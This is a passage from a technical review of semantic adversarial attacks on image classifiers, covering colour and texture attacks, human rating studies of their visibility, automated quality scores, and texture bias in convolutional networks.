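Smoothness doesn't fully explain which adversarial images still fool a classifier after compression. In *GLoFool*, Agarla and Cavallaro (2024) attacked ResNet-18 and then compressed the altered images with JPEG at quality 75. ColorFool's success rate fell from 93.0 to 55.1 per cent, while Natural Color Fool's barely changed, from 92.7 to 93.0 per cent. Both attacks make smooth changes, but ColorFool stops at the first wrong label, so slight damage to the picture may restore the right one. Natural Color Fool keeps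 searching for the most damaging colours, so its images are probably misclassified by a wider margin.

### What the constraints assume

ColorFool treats every colour as acceptable for anything outside its four sensitive categories. This is reasonable for curtains, but bananas and lions also have familiar colours, and the method doesn't protect them. It also applies the same colour shift to all the unprotected regions, so a dog and the sofa behind it can both shift towards purple.

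cAdv takes the uncertainty of a colourisation network as a guide to what people will accept. This covers far more objects than a list of four, and nobody has to write the list. But the attack averages that uncertainty over clusters of similar colours, which need not match objects. A grey car and a grey road can fall into the same cluster, even though only the road has to be grey.

Natural Color Fool assumes that colours found on real objects will look right together after blending and a single transformation. It also relies on ADE20K's 150 broad classes, one of which covers animals of all kinds, so the palette for a photograph of a dog might come from a zebra or a flamingo. Yuan and colleagues measured appearance only with NIMA, and their images scored slightly below the originals. Fazlija and colleagues later showed images from cAdv and Natural Color Fool to human raters.

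All three methods also assume that new colours leave the correct label unchanged. ImageNet has separate labels for the red fox and the grey fox, and for several small birds that differ mainly in plumage. ColorFool may turn a red fox grey. A colourisation network that receives only lightness may make uncertain predictions about a bird's colours in exactly the cases where they identify the species, and cAdv would then allow those colours to change. None of the three papers includes a test in which people name the object in the altered images, so the correct label may have changed in some of the recorded successes.

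### Newer attacks on separate regions

GLoFool, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, drops the idea of natural colour ranges, although one of ColorFool's designers helped create it. Agarla and Cavallaro first apply six ordinary photo filters, such as contrast and sepia, in random order and at random strengths. They then divide the image with Segment Anything, a model that finds the boundaries of objects without naming them, and give each region its own colour shift:

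(a*, b*) becomes (a* + r cos θ, b* + r sin θ)

The attack chooses the angle θ at random and the distance r at random up to a limit that grows with each trial. With about 50 regions in a typical image, it can choose from far more combinations of colours than ColorFool can. It is black-box and makes up to 1,500 trials.

The extra freedom matters most against stronger classifiers. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network from 2022, misclassified only 3.6 per cent of the unaltered test images. ColorFool changed its prediction 50.7 per cent of the time, and the version of GLoFool built for transfer did so 90.6 per cent of the time. The photo filters alone achieved 37.2 per cent and the regional shifts alone 58.1 per cent, so the attack needed both to reach its full success rate.

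This version also keeps searching until it has found three adversarial images, then returns the third. This left its success rate against ConvNeXt-L unchanged but raised its average success rate after defences from 52.2 to 58.0 per cent. That is consistent with the idea that ColorFool's images are fragile because it stops at the first wrong label.

GLoFool's changes are very visible. Its images for ConvNeXt-L differed from the originals by an average of 34 CIELAB units, compared with 44 for ColorFool's. Agarla and Cavallaro judged quality with formulas and example pictures, without human raters. The method does not distinguish a face from a curtain, so how plausible its images look depends on finding a successful one before the colour shifts become large.

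*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, September 2026) describes an attack in which a multimodal model uses the photograph and its correct label to propose edits in words, and an image generator carries them out. One kind of edit gives the object a new material or colour, another changes the background, and a third changes the weather. The attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores and may submit at most 100 images.

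After each round, the multimodal model receives the scores and proposes more specific versions of the best edit. The attack also combines edits and keeps a combination only if it scores better than its parts. When an image fools the classifier, the multimodal model compares it with the original and rejects it if the main subject has changed or the edit looks implausible.

This constraint can use whatever the model has learned about objects, so it could in principle preserve the yellow of a banana as well as the blue of the sky. But the same model both generates the edits and checks them, so an error in what it has learned about natural appearance could pass through both steps.

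Another problem is that an edit may name an ImageNet category. If it asks for a honeycomb surface, for example, "honeycomb" is a reasonable prediction. Song and colleagues found that 0.9 to 6.5 per cent of the proposed edits did this, and they counted predictions of the named category as failed attacks.

Their method succeeded more often than four earlier query-based attacks on all eight classifiers they tested, including two adversarially trained ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour, because a successful image may combine a repainted object with fog and a new background, and the earlier attacks mostly worked within limits on pixel changes. Many of the written edits also worked on other photographs of the same class. Like the blue road and the green golf-cart tint, this suggests that some mistakes depend on what a classifier has learned about a whole class rather than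 the details of one picture.

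## The same recoloured images shown to a robust classifier and to people

The papers that introduced the colour attacks used different classifiers and photographs, and most did not ask people to judge the results. Fazlija and colleagues ran three of the attacks on the same set of photographs against the same robust classifier: the hue–saturation shift, cAdv (which steers a colourisation network) and Natural Color Fool (which borrows palettes from real scenes). They then asked people how modified the images that fooled the classifier looked.

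### The classifier and the photographs

The classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity bound of 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose a robust network so that an attack could not succeed with small pixel changes alone.

Fazlija and colleagues used only ImageNet photographs that show exactly one ImageNet object, because an attack on a picture of a teddy bear in a cradle could "succeed" by switching the classifier's answer from one correct label to the other. For each class, they took the five photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence. They inspected these by hand, cropped or removed any with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing, and aimed to keep three per class. This left 2,966 photographs. The classifier labelled all of them correctly before they were altered, so the success rates don't include errors it would have made anyway.

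### The raters

Volunteers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, first had to read five colour-vision test plates and then spot the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The instructions listed filters, partial recolouring and unnatural colours as modifications, and included a greyscale photograph as one example.

Each person who passed saw 106 images, one at a time: 50 unaltered photographs, 50 successful images from a single attack, and six attention checks. Some of the checks were badly distorted pictures, and others contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. That left 74 people for the hue–saturation shift and 61 for each of the other two attacks.

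People rated each image from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real", and typically spent about six seconds on it. They were more alert than ordinary viewers because they knew some images were edited and had just practised finding the edits.

### Why the study tests for equivalence

Finding that the average ratings of altered and unaltered images are not statistically significantly different is weak evidence that a change is unnoticeable. Suppose a small study finds a gap of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But the data are also compatible with a large gap of 0.7. The fewer people an attacker recruits, the wider the interval becomes and the easier it is to get a non-significant result.

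An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the attacker. Let D be the average rating of unaltered images minus the average rating of altered ones. The test starts from the assumption that the two kinds of image look different, and the attack passes only if the data reject both of these hypotheses at the 5 per cent level:

D < −0.2

D > 0.2

This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for D to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above fails because its interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.63. A larger study with a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05 passes, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.13.

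Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin of 0.2 from their own data. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of the three colour experiments and averaged each group's ratings of the unaltered photographs. These averages differed from the average for all raters by up to 0.19. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary with the choice of raters, and a difference of 0.2 has no special meaning for a real attacker. No attack came close to passing, so the exact margin does not affect the result.

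### The results

| Attack | Success rate against the classifier | Rating of altered images | Rating of unaltered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue–saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | +0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | +0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | +1.03 | 2.72 |

All three attacks failed the equivalence test, with gaps about ten to fourteen times the margin. A study with too few ratings can fail this test even if people don't notice the changes, but these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Three newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They succeeded on 8 to 45 per cent of the photographs and also failed the test, with average ratings between −1.39 and −0.52.

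Natural Color Fool was the most effective attack against the classifier and the easiest for people to detect. cAdv's images looked almost as modified but succeeded only a third as often, so a attack's visibility does not reliably indicate its success rate. Fazlija and colleagues also ran the altered images through four ordinary classifiers and found almost no relationship between how conspicuous an image was and how many classifiers it fooled. For the three colour attacks, the rank correlation between an image's rating and the number of classifiers it fooled was between −0.03 and 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order.

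The hue–saturation shift's better rating is hard to interpret, because people saw only images that fooled the classifier. The shift succeeded on about 420 photographs and Natural Color Fool on about 2,700, so the raters judged the two attacks on different pictures. The shift's search also starts with small saturation changes, so it may have succeeded mainly on photographs where a mild change was enough. Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as subtly greyish, cAdv's as having distinct patches of colour, and Natural Color Fool's as strongly coloured all over. In their example, Natural Color Fool turns a green lizard an unrealistic red.

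### Why the hue–saturation shift rarely succeeded

The hue–saturation shift fooled this robust classifier on only 14.2 per cent of the photographs. In Hosseini and Poovendran's original test, the same shift lowered a robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent. Both studies allowed 1,000 trials, so the length of the search does not explain the difference.

The CIFAR-10 result was probably not due to chance either. When Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 networks, it fooled their adversarially trained network on 96.6 per cent of images and an ordinarily trained version on 86.7 per cent.

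Image size is another possible cause. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so it shows little detail and a classifier may have to rely more on colour. But larger images alone do not stop the attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried it on ImageNet photographs chosen at random within each class, and it changed an ordinary ResNet-50's prediction 88.9 per cent of the time. ImageNet should also be easier to attack because each image has 999 possible wrong labels, compared with nine in CIFAR-10.

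The choice of photographs is a more likely explanation. Fazlija and colleagues picked the ones that were easiest for their classifier, so the correct label probably scored far above the others, and a colour shift had to close that gap to change the prediction. Hosseini and Poovendran used ordinary test images, including many that the network classified with less confidence.

Results from Yuan and colleagues support this. They used Inception-v3, an ordinary network, to make hue-shifted images, then tested the images on three adversarially trained ImageNet networks. These networks misclassified 50 to 56 per cent of the shifted images, compared with 20 to 29 per cent of the unaltered ones. The shifts added 26 to 30 percentage points of error, even though Yuan and colleagues had not searched for shifts that fooled these networks. Fazlija and colleagues did search directly against their target,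 but succeeded less often.

This explanation remains a conjecture. The robust networks in these studies differ in design and training, and Fazlija and colleagues did not test the explanation by repeating the attack on randomly chosen photographs. Still, because the photographs were easy, 14.2 per cent is a poor estimate of how well robust ImageNet classifiers resist colour shifts in general. Natural Color Fool attacked the same photographs, which makes its 92.2 per cent more impressive.

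### Automated quality scores

Many papers on colour attacks use automated scores to judge how good their images look. Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight such scores, ranked the six attacks on each, and gave each attack 0 to 5 points for its place in each ranking. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, although people had given it the worst average rating.

The table shows these results alongside NIMA scores that Yuan and colleagues calculated for the same three attacks on a different set of photographs. Higher values are better in every column except the Fréchet distance.

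| Images | NIMA, technical | NIMA, aesthetic | Fréchet distance | Points from eight measures | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.03 | 4.46 | – | – | +0.92 to +1.03 |
| Hue–saturation shift | 4.92 | 4.33 | 1,329 | 21 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | 4.72 | 4.22 | 548 | 19 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.94 | 4.36 | 147 | 31 | −1.69 |

The Fréchet distance is a common way to measure the realism of generated images. A neural network turns each image into a list of features. The distance compares the average and spread of those features between two collections of images, so it doesn't compare each altered photograph with its original.

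This probably gave Natural Color Fool an unfair advantage. The attack succeeded on nearly every photograph, so its collection shows nearly the same objects as the unaltered one. The hue–saturation shift's collection contains only about a seventh of the photographs, so it has a different mix of objects. The distance also tends to come out too high for small collections. The realism score may therefore partly reflect how often each attack fooled the classifier.

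Measures that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they did not match people's judgements well either. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS. TOPIQ, a neural network that scores image quality, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.46 for the hue–saturation shift, 0.13 for Natural Color Fool and −0.06 for cAdv.

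Some of this weak agreement may come from the ratings. Hue-shifted images received about nine ratings each on average, cAdv images between three and four, and Natural Color Fool images fewer than two. An average of one or two ratings is unreliable, so no measure can predict it closely. Most cAdv and Natural Color Fool images also scored near the bottom of the scale, which leaves few differences to predict.

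A multimodal model, GPT-4o, did better. Fazlija and colleagues gave it guidelines based on the raters' instructions and asked it to use the same scale. Its average ratings were +1.81 for the unaltered photographs, −0.91 for the hue–saturation shift, −1.41 for cAdv and −1.50 for Natural Color Fool, the same order as the human ratings. They estimated that rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study of one attack. They recommend using the model only as a rough first check.

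### What NIMA measures

Two of the attack papers rely on *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017), which was not among the measures in that comparison. NIMA predicts how people would rate an image and does not compare it with an original, so it can give a high score to an attractive picture with the wrong colours.

When Shamsabadi and colleagues scored images made to fool ResNet-50, the hue–saturation shift raised the average NIMA score on two of three datasets, though few people would say that turning a frog purple makes a photograph more natural. The average rose from 4.91 to 5.01 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.02 to 5.05 on a set of scene photographs, but fell from 5.23 to 4.80 on ImageNet.

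Yuan and colleagues found that Natural Color Fool lowered both NIMA scores by less than 0.1. They took this as evidence that the attack preserves image quality, and described its results as "human-imperceptible". When people judged the images, the gap was 2.7 points out of a possible four. The two tests used different photographs and different target classifiers, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, a small change in NIMA is weak evidence that people will not notice an edit.

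ColorFool was not part of the human study, so its claim to natural colours remains untested.

### The attack papers' claims about human viewers

Hosseini and Poovendran described their images as smooth and natural-looking without asking anyone to rate them. Bhattad and colleagues wrote that people could easily tell the hue-shifted images from real ones, and presented cAdv as the realistic alternative. The human ratings support their criticism of the hue–saturation shift but not their claim that cAdv looks realistic, since its images looked more modified than the shifted ones.

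In Bhattad and colleagues' test, people picked cAdv's images as the realistic ones nearly half the time. Several differences could explain why Fazlija and colleagues got such a different result. Their raters had no three-second limit, had passed a screening test and were looking for edits. Bhattad and colleagues also used only ten object classes and attacked an ordinary ResNet-50.

The choice of target may matter most, because a robust classifier can force an attack to make larger edits before the label changes. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason their images looked worse than the examples in the original papers, though they add that those papers may have picked flattering examples. The first explanation fits the hue–saturation shift and cAdv, which both keep altering an image until its label changes. It fits Natural Color Fool less well, because that attack always searches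 for the most damaging palette, even when a milder one would be enough. Showing raters images made against an ordinary ResNet-50 would separate the two explanations, but the study did not include any.

The raters judged only whether someone had edited a picture, so their ratings don't show whether they would still have named the recoloured objects correctly.

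## Transferring texture from one image to another

Besides their recolouring attack, cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues introduced tAdv, which gives a picture some of the surface texture of another photograph. In one example, a lighthouse takes on texture from a photograph of a nautilus, a sea creature with a spiral shell, and the classifier labels the picture "nautilus". The lighthouse has to keep its own shape, so the attack needs a numerical description of texture that leaves out where things are in the picture.

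### How a Gram matrix describes texture

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one feature, such as a diagonal edge or a speckled patch, occurs at each position in the image. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

Gij = sum over positions p of fi,p × fj,p

Suppose a layer has two channels and only three positions. Channel 1 is (1, 0, 2) and channel 2 is (0, 1, 1). The entries are:

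G11 = 1² + 0² + 2² = 5

G22 = 0² + 1² + 1² = 2

G12 = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2

Reversing the order of the positions in both channels gives (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the entries are still 5, 2 and 2. Any other reordering applied to both channels also leaves the entries unchanged, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But if only channel 2 changes to (1, 1, 0), G12 falls to 1, because channel 1's strongest response now coincides with a zero in channel 2. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where.

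Gram matrices ignore where features appear in an image, which suits texture, because a brick wall is still a brick wall if its bricks swap places. The pattern within each brick also survives, since a number in a deep layer describes a patch of the image rather than a single pixel. In 2015, Leon Gatys and colleagues used Gram matrices to generate textures. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the matrices matched those of a photograph. According to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), the results lose the original's spatial structure but keep the texture properties that people notice.

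tAdv uses a cross-layer version, which multiplies channels from two adjacent layers of VGG-19. The deeper layer has a coarser grid, so the attack first enlarges it to match the finer one. Suppose a fine channel is (1, 0, 2, 1) and a coarse channel is (0, 3), which becomes (0, 0, 3, 3) if enlarging simply repeats each value. Their entry is 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9. If the coarse channel were (3, 0), the entry would be only 3. The cross-layer matrix thus records whether fine details appear inside particular larger patterns. Bhattad and colleagues found that it gave more natural pictures than the ordinary version and made the amount of added texture easier to control.

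### The attack and its stopping rule

Write x for the image under attack, s for the photograph that supplies the texture, and t for the wrong label the attacker wants. tAdv adjusts the pixels of x to solve this problem:

minimise over x: α × T(x, s) + β × J(F(x), t)

T adds up the squared differences between the cross-layer Gram matrices of x and s, scaled by how much the entries of x's matrix vary. J is the same classification loss as in cAdv. The usual settings are α = 250 and β = 0.001, so most of the change to the image comes from the texture term.

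tAdv omits the term that artists' style-transfer programs normally add to preserve a picture's content. Instead, it starts from the original photograph and relies on two other choices to keep the result believable.

Bhattad and colleagues tried three texture sources: a random image, a random image of the target class, and the target-class image closest to the victim image in a network's feature space. With each source, the attack succeeded against ResNet-50 at least 98 per cent of the time, but the first two left more visible artefacts. The closest image already has similar statistics to the victim image, so the attack has to change less.

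The second is early stopping. The attack runs only 14 steps of L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves. A stronger version runs up to three rounds of 14 steps and stops after any round in which the classifier's confidence in the target label exceeds 0.9.

Limiting the optimiser to 14 steps only loosely constrains how plausible the image stays, because the distance the image moves in those steps depends on the settings. In one test with β set to zero, raising α from 250 to 500 increased the success rate from 25.0 to 99.6 per cent. When β is zero, α only rescales the objective and cannot change which image minimises it, so the success rate presumably rose because the optimiser got further before it stopped.

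The 99.6 per cent is also surprising because it implies that borrowed texture alone makes ResNet-50 give the target label, even though the attack never used ResNet-50's predictions. Such images should fool similar networks about as often. But in the main experiments, which did use the classification loss, ResNet-152 misclassified at most 22 per cent of tAdv's images. Three of the four success rates listed for β = 0 are also identical to those for β = 0.0001, so a reporting error is possible. The result needs repeating before anyone treats it as evidence about texture.

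### Success, transfer and appearance

Bhattad and colleagues tested tAdv on the same ten ImageNet classes as cAdv. With the usual settings, tAdv produced the chosen wrong label 98 per cent of the time on ResNet-50 and more than 99 per cent on two other networks. The table shows how often images made to fool ResNet-50 still caused a mistake after filtering or on another network. The 4-bit filter rounds each colour component to one of 16 levels.

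| Attack | After JPEG (%) | After 4-bit rounding (%) | Ordinary ResNet-152 (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet-152 (%) | Picked as realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner pixel attack | 11.5 | 12.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| tAdv, α = 250, one round | 32.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| tAdv, α = 250, three rounds | 36.3 | 67.7 | 15.2 | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| tAdv, α = 1,000, three rounds | 35.2 | 61.4 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 0.41 |

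Texture consists largely of fine detail, which JPEG compression tends to remove. This may be why JPEG stopped more of tAdv's images than of cAdv's, whose colour changes are smooth. Similarly, tAdv fooled the adversarially trained network less often than the ordinary one, but neither defence was tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

In the same user study as cAdv, where 0.5 is an even split, tAdv scored 0.43, although its largest pixel changes averaged 0.20, about six times a bound of 8/255. A pixel attack with largest changes of about the same size scored 0.36, but the comparison favours tAdv because the pixel attack's overall change was nearly three times as large in the L2 norm. Scores also varied with the subject of the image, as they did for cAdv. The three-round version of tAdv scored 0.58 for mergansers and 0.25 for photocopiers.

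### Hiding an attack in stains and snow

tAdv changes the whole picture, which is easy in a digital file and hard in the street. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, confined the new texture to a region that the attacker chooses, so that someone could print it and attach it to an object. In their best-known example, a stop sign acquires what look like stains, snow or discoloured paint.

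The attacker also supplies a reference picture of the desired style. The attack then solves:

minimise over x: Lstyle + Lcontent + Lsmooth + λ × Ladv

Lstyle compares the within-layer Gram matrices of the altered image with those of the reference image. Lcontent compares the altered image's deep features with the original's position by position, which preserves the layout. Lsmooth penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and Ladv pushes the classifier towards a mistake. After each step, a mask restores every pixel outside the chosen region.

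A printed pattern also has to work from different angles and in different light, so during optimisation the attack rotates, resizes and tints the altered image and places it on random backgrounds. It then optimises the image against the transformation that weakens the attack most.

Pixels may change by any amount. Whether the result looks plausible depends on the attacker choosing a style that suits the place, such as mud on a road sign, because the formula would also allow mud on a framed portrait.

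Duan and colleagues made their images using one VGG-19 network and tested them on another, trained separately. From 150 photographs, they obtained 122 images that produced the chosen wrong label (81 per cent). A pixel attack with a bound of 16/255 produced 132 such images, and an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed pattern, produced 101. In a separate test, enlarging the region raised the success rate by up to 40 percentage points, and increasing λ raised it by up to 20.

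They then showed the successful images one at a time to 130 people. Participants called the camouflaged images "natural and realistic" 80.7 per cent of the time, the pixel attack's images 77.3 per cent and the patches 19.0 per cent. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. Participants saw no unaltered photographs, so the study did not measure how much less natural the camouflage looked than a real picture.

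For the physical tests, Duan and colleagues printed the patterns on A3 or A4 paper and took 20 photographs of each from various angles and distances. A patch of wood texture on a tree made the classifier report a street sign, a cartoon logo turned a jersey into an "Irish terrier", and stains turned a street sign into a "barbershop". The pixel attack worked on the tree only with a bound of 128/255, which makes the changes very visible, and it failed on the jersey even then. The paper gives no overall success rate for printed patterns, so these examples don't show how often the attack works. It also doesn't test an adversarially trained network.

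### Changing the mean and spread of each feature

A layer with 512 channels has more than 130,000 distinct Gram entries. A smaller description of style keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which is 1,024 numbers. The two descriptions are related because matching Gram matrices amounts to matching the overall distribution of features, according to a proof cited in *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026), and means and standard deviations are the simplest summary of a distribution.

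Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, attacked these statistics directly. Their attack passes an image through the early layers of VGG-19 and changes each channel B, which has mean μ, as follows:

B′ = a × (B − μ) + b × μ

The attacker uses gradient descent to choose a and b separately for each channel. Both must lie between 2/3 and 1.5 for untargeted attacks, and between 1/2 and 2 for targeted ones.

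With a = 2/3 and b = 1.5, the earlier channel (1, 0, 2), whose mean is 1, becomes roughly (1.5, 0.83, 2.17). The third position still has the strongest response and the second the weakest. This transformation preserves the pattern within every channel, whereas tAdv has to stop early to protect the layout because the Gram matrix ignores it.

A second network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into a picture. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of images from the same class, treating any difference between the two as a difference of style. The attack also penalises altered features that the decoder cannot reproduce faithfully.

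"Style" here covers more than texture. When Xu and colleagues changed only the means, the background and overall colour shifted most. Changing only the standard deviations tended to affect object shape and relative colour, so some of these edits change properties that people use to recognise things.

In a study with 110 users, people picked the altered image over the original as the realistic one 42 per cent of the time. They preferred this attack to cAdv 67 per cent of the time.

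The attack was very effective against networks trained on pixel attacks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method from 77.8 to 7.1 per cent, while a pixel attack lowered it only to 41.4. The accuracy of a TRADES network fell from 85.0 to 8.6 per cent, and that of an adversarially trained ImageNet network with layers that denoise its features fell from 51.3 to 1.3. Passing CIFAR-10 images through the decoder without changing their statistics lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so poor reconstruction did not cause the large drops.

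Xu and colleagues also tested tAdv directly on a robust network as part of a small experiment. They trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with full access to the model. Their version of tAdv took its texture from a random training image. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Style statistics | tAdv | Pixel attack, 4/255 |
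|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| On pixel attacks | 78.1 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 44.2 |
| On tAdv | 76.9 | 95.7 | 66.2 | 62.5 |
| On style statistics | 82.4 | 73.3 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

In this test, a direct tAdv attack on a robust network succeeded 79 per cent of the time, though the network already misclassified 22 per cent of unaltered images. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 in Bhattad and colleagues' test had seemed safe from tAdv because transfer rates were low. Training on pixel attacks helped somewhat against tAdv, and training on tAdv helped against pixel attacks, possibly because both attacks add fine detail. Neither kind of training helped much against changes in style statistics.

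### Texture attacks built on image generators

Most newer attacks generate texture with a diffusion model, which has learned from photographs what surfaces look like. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them with tAdv on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The first two columns below use images made using ResNet-50. The last column uses images made using an ordinary ViT-B, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and tested on an adversarially trained one. All figures are error rates in per cent.

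| Attack | ResNet-50 | Average of nine other networks | Adversarially trained ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| tAdv | 99.0 | 26.0 | 11.3 |
| Natural Color Fool | 91.4 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| DiffPGD | 96.8 | 57.5 | 19.7 |
| ACA | 88.3 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
| APA | 99.7 | 88.0 | 42.1 |

DiffPGD adds pixel changes and has a diffusion model redraw the result, which makes the changes look more like natural texture. ACA and APA find the starting noise from which the model would produce the original photograph, then alter that noise until the regenerated picture fools the substitute classifier. APA, Jiang and colleagues' method, first fine-tunes the diffusion model on the photograph so that altered noise still gives a similar picture. It also uses partly denoised pictures to avoid tailoring the attack too closely to one classifier.

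Diffusion attacks improve on tAdv mainly in transfer to other networks. tAdv fools the network it has access to but few others, and *TRAIL* (2025) suggests this is because a texture change that crosses one classifier's decision boundary may not matter to another classifier. Diffusion attacks can change texture, colour and small structures together, so they have more chances to alter something that several networks rely on. This also makes their success weaker evidence about texture in particular.

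APA's gain in appearance is less certain. Its images had an LPIPS distance of 0.23 from the originals, closer than ACA's at 0.37 but farther than cAdv's at 0.15. A version that alters the text prompt instead of the noise reduced the distance to 0.09, but its average success on other networks fell to 62 per cent. Jiang and colleagues based this comparison on automated scores and example pictures, and Fazlija and colleagues had found such scores unreliable for colour attacks.

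Physical attacks have also moved away from copying a single reference picture. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on clean and damaged traffic signs. A short list of numbers, the "damage style code", controls the rust, cracks, peeling paint and dirt it produces, and the attack adjusts this code until the classifier misclassifies the sign. Damage learned from real signs should suit a sign better than a texture applied using global statistics. Adding images with this generated damage to the training data also improved recognition of signs with real damage.

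*The Outline of Deception* uses Gram matrices only to hide its patches. A style loss makes the texture of each edge patch match the sign around it, and a separate term optimises the patch to fool the classifier.

Other recent work repaints whole objects. *Tex3D* (2026) describes textures for three-dimensional objects that a robot handles. These textures raised the failure rate of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, from 24 to 88 per cent. *UniTexture* (2026) extends the idea to a single texture that an attacker can reuse across many tasks. This attack does not change the object's shape, so a person would still know what to pick up.

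### When texture decides the right label

A chair covered in brick is still a chair, but some ImageNet labels depend on texture. The dataset has labels for both velvet and wool, and a patch of velvet given the texture of wool is, as far as a photograph can show, wool. Some of ImageNet's dog breeds also differ mainly in coat, so an attack that gives one terrier the coat of another may change the correct label.

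tAdv is especially exposed to this problem because it takes its texture from the class it wants the classifier to report. Bhattad and colleagues largely avoided it by choosing ten very different classes, including tarantula, umbrella and pretzel. No amount of pretzel texture makes an umbrella a pretzel. Their success rates therefore tell us little about how often tAdv would produce genuine adversarial examples among dog breeds or fabrics.

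Xu and colleagues' training pairs offer some protection, since differences within a class don't change the label. But the decoder learns from all classes together, and a variation in coat that occurs within one class of cats could be what distinguishes two classes of dogs.

Human labels can show whether an altered image of an everyday category still belongs to its intended class. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 2,400 images made by altering the style inputs of an image generator. The majority label matched the intended class for 98.7 per cent (about 31 failures), compared with 99.7 per cent (about 7 failures) for images made by altering the generator's noise. The test used only 12 classes, ten of them kinds of scene, so the labels were easy to preserve.

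*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies patterns that people take for advertisements or graffiti but a car's software reports as traffic signs. Such an attack fails if people see a sign too. In the paper's test of an earlier diffusion-based method, 68 per cent of participants recognised the images as traffic signs. Many of the images still contained the word "STOP" or a speed limit, so the software had made no mistake. *NatADiff* (2025) may have a similar problem with ordinary classifiers, because its diffusion attack deliberately adds visual features of the wrong class to the picture.

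One remedy is to count only mistakes between broad groups, as Shamsabadi and colleagues did by grouping all dog breeds together. This removes the doubtful cases, along with any real mistakes between breeds. The other remedy is to ask people to name what they see and apply Fazlija and colleagues' first condition, that the most common human label must stay the same.

For skin disease, the second remedy requires specialists. Dermatologists examine features such as scaling, crusting and the pattern of pigment, so transferring these from one lesion to another could change the diagnosis. Most people would call both the original and the altered picture "a rash", so their agreement would not show whether the medical label was still correct.

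## Whether reliance on texture explains the failures

A classifier that identifies objects mainly by their surface texture might call a brick-covered chair a wall. This tendency, called texture bias, would explain why some semantic attacks fool networks but not people. The best-known evidence for it comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which compared people and convolutional networks on pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different objects. The experiment did not involve attacks.

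### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures showed skin or fur. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so the bottle textures showed many bottles crowded together. All four networks in the study classified all of these photographs correctly.

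They then used Gram-matrix style transfer to give each object the texture of another category, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The participants were told there was no right answer. The networks chose from the same 16 categories.

Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a classifier gives these six answers:

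| Shape | Texture | Answer | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Elephant | Elephant | Texture |
| Bottle | Clock | Clock | Texture |
| Car | Dog | Car | Shape |
| Bear | Keyboard | Oven | Neither |
| Knife | Bird | Bird | Texture |
| Chair | Bicycle | Truck | Neither |

Its shape bias is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. The calculation excludes the answers "oven" and "truck", so a hundred more answers like them would not change the figure.

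People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks scored 42.9 per cent (AlexNet), 31.2 (GoogLeNet), 22.1 (ResNet-50) and 17.2 (VGG-16).

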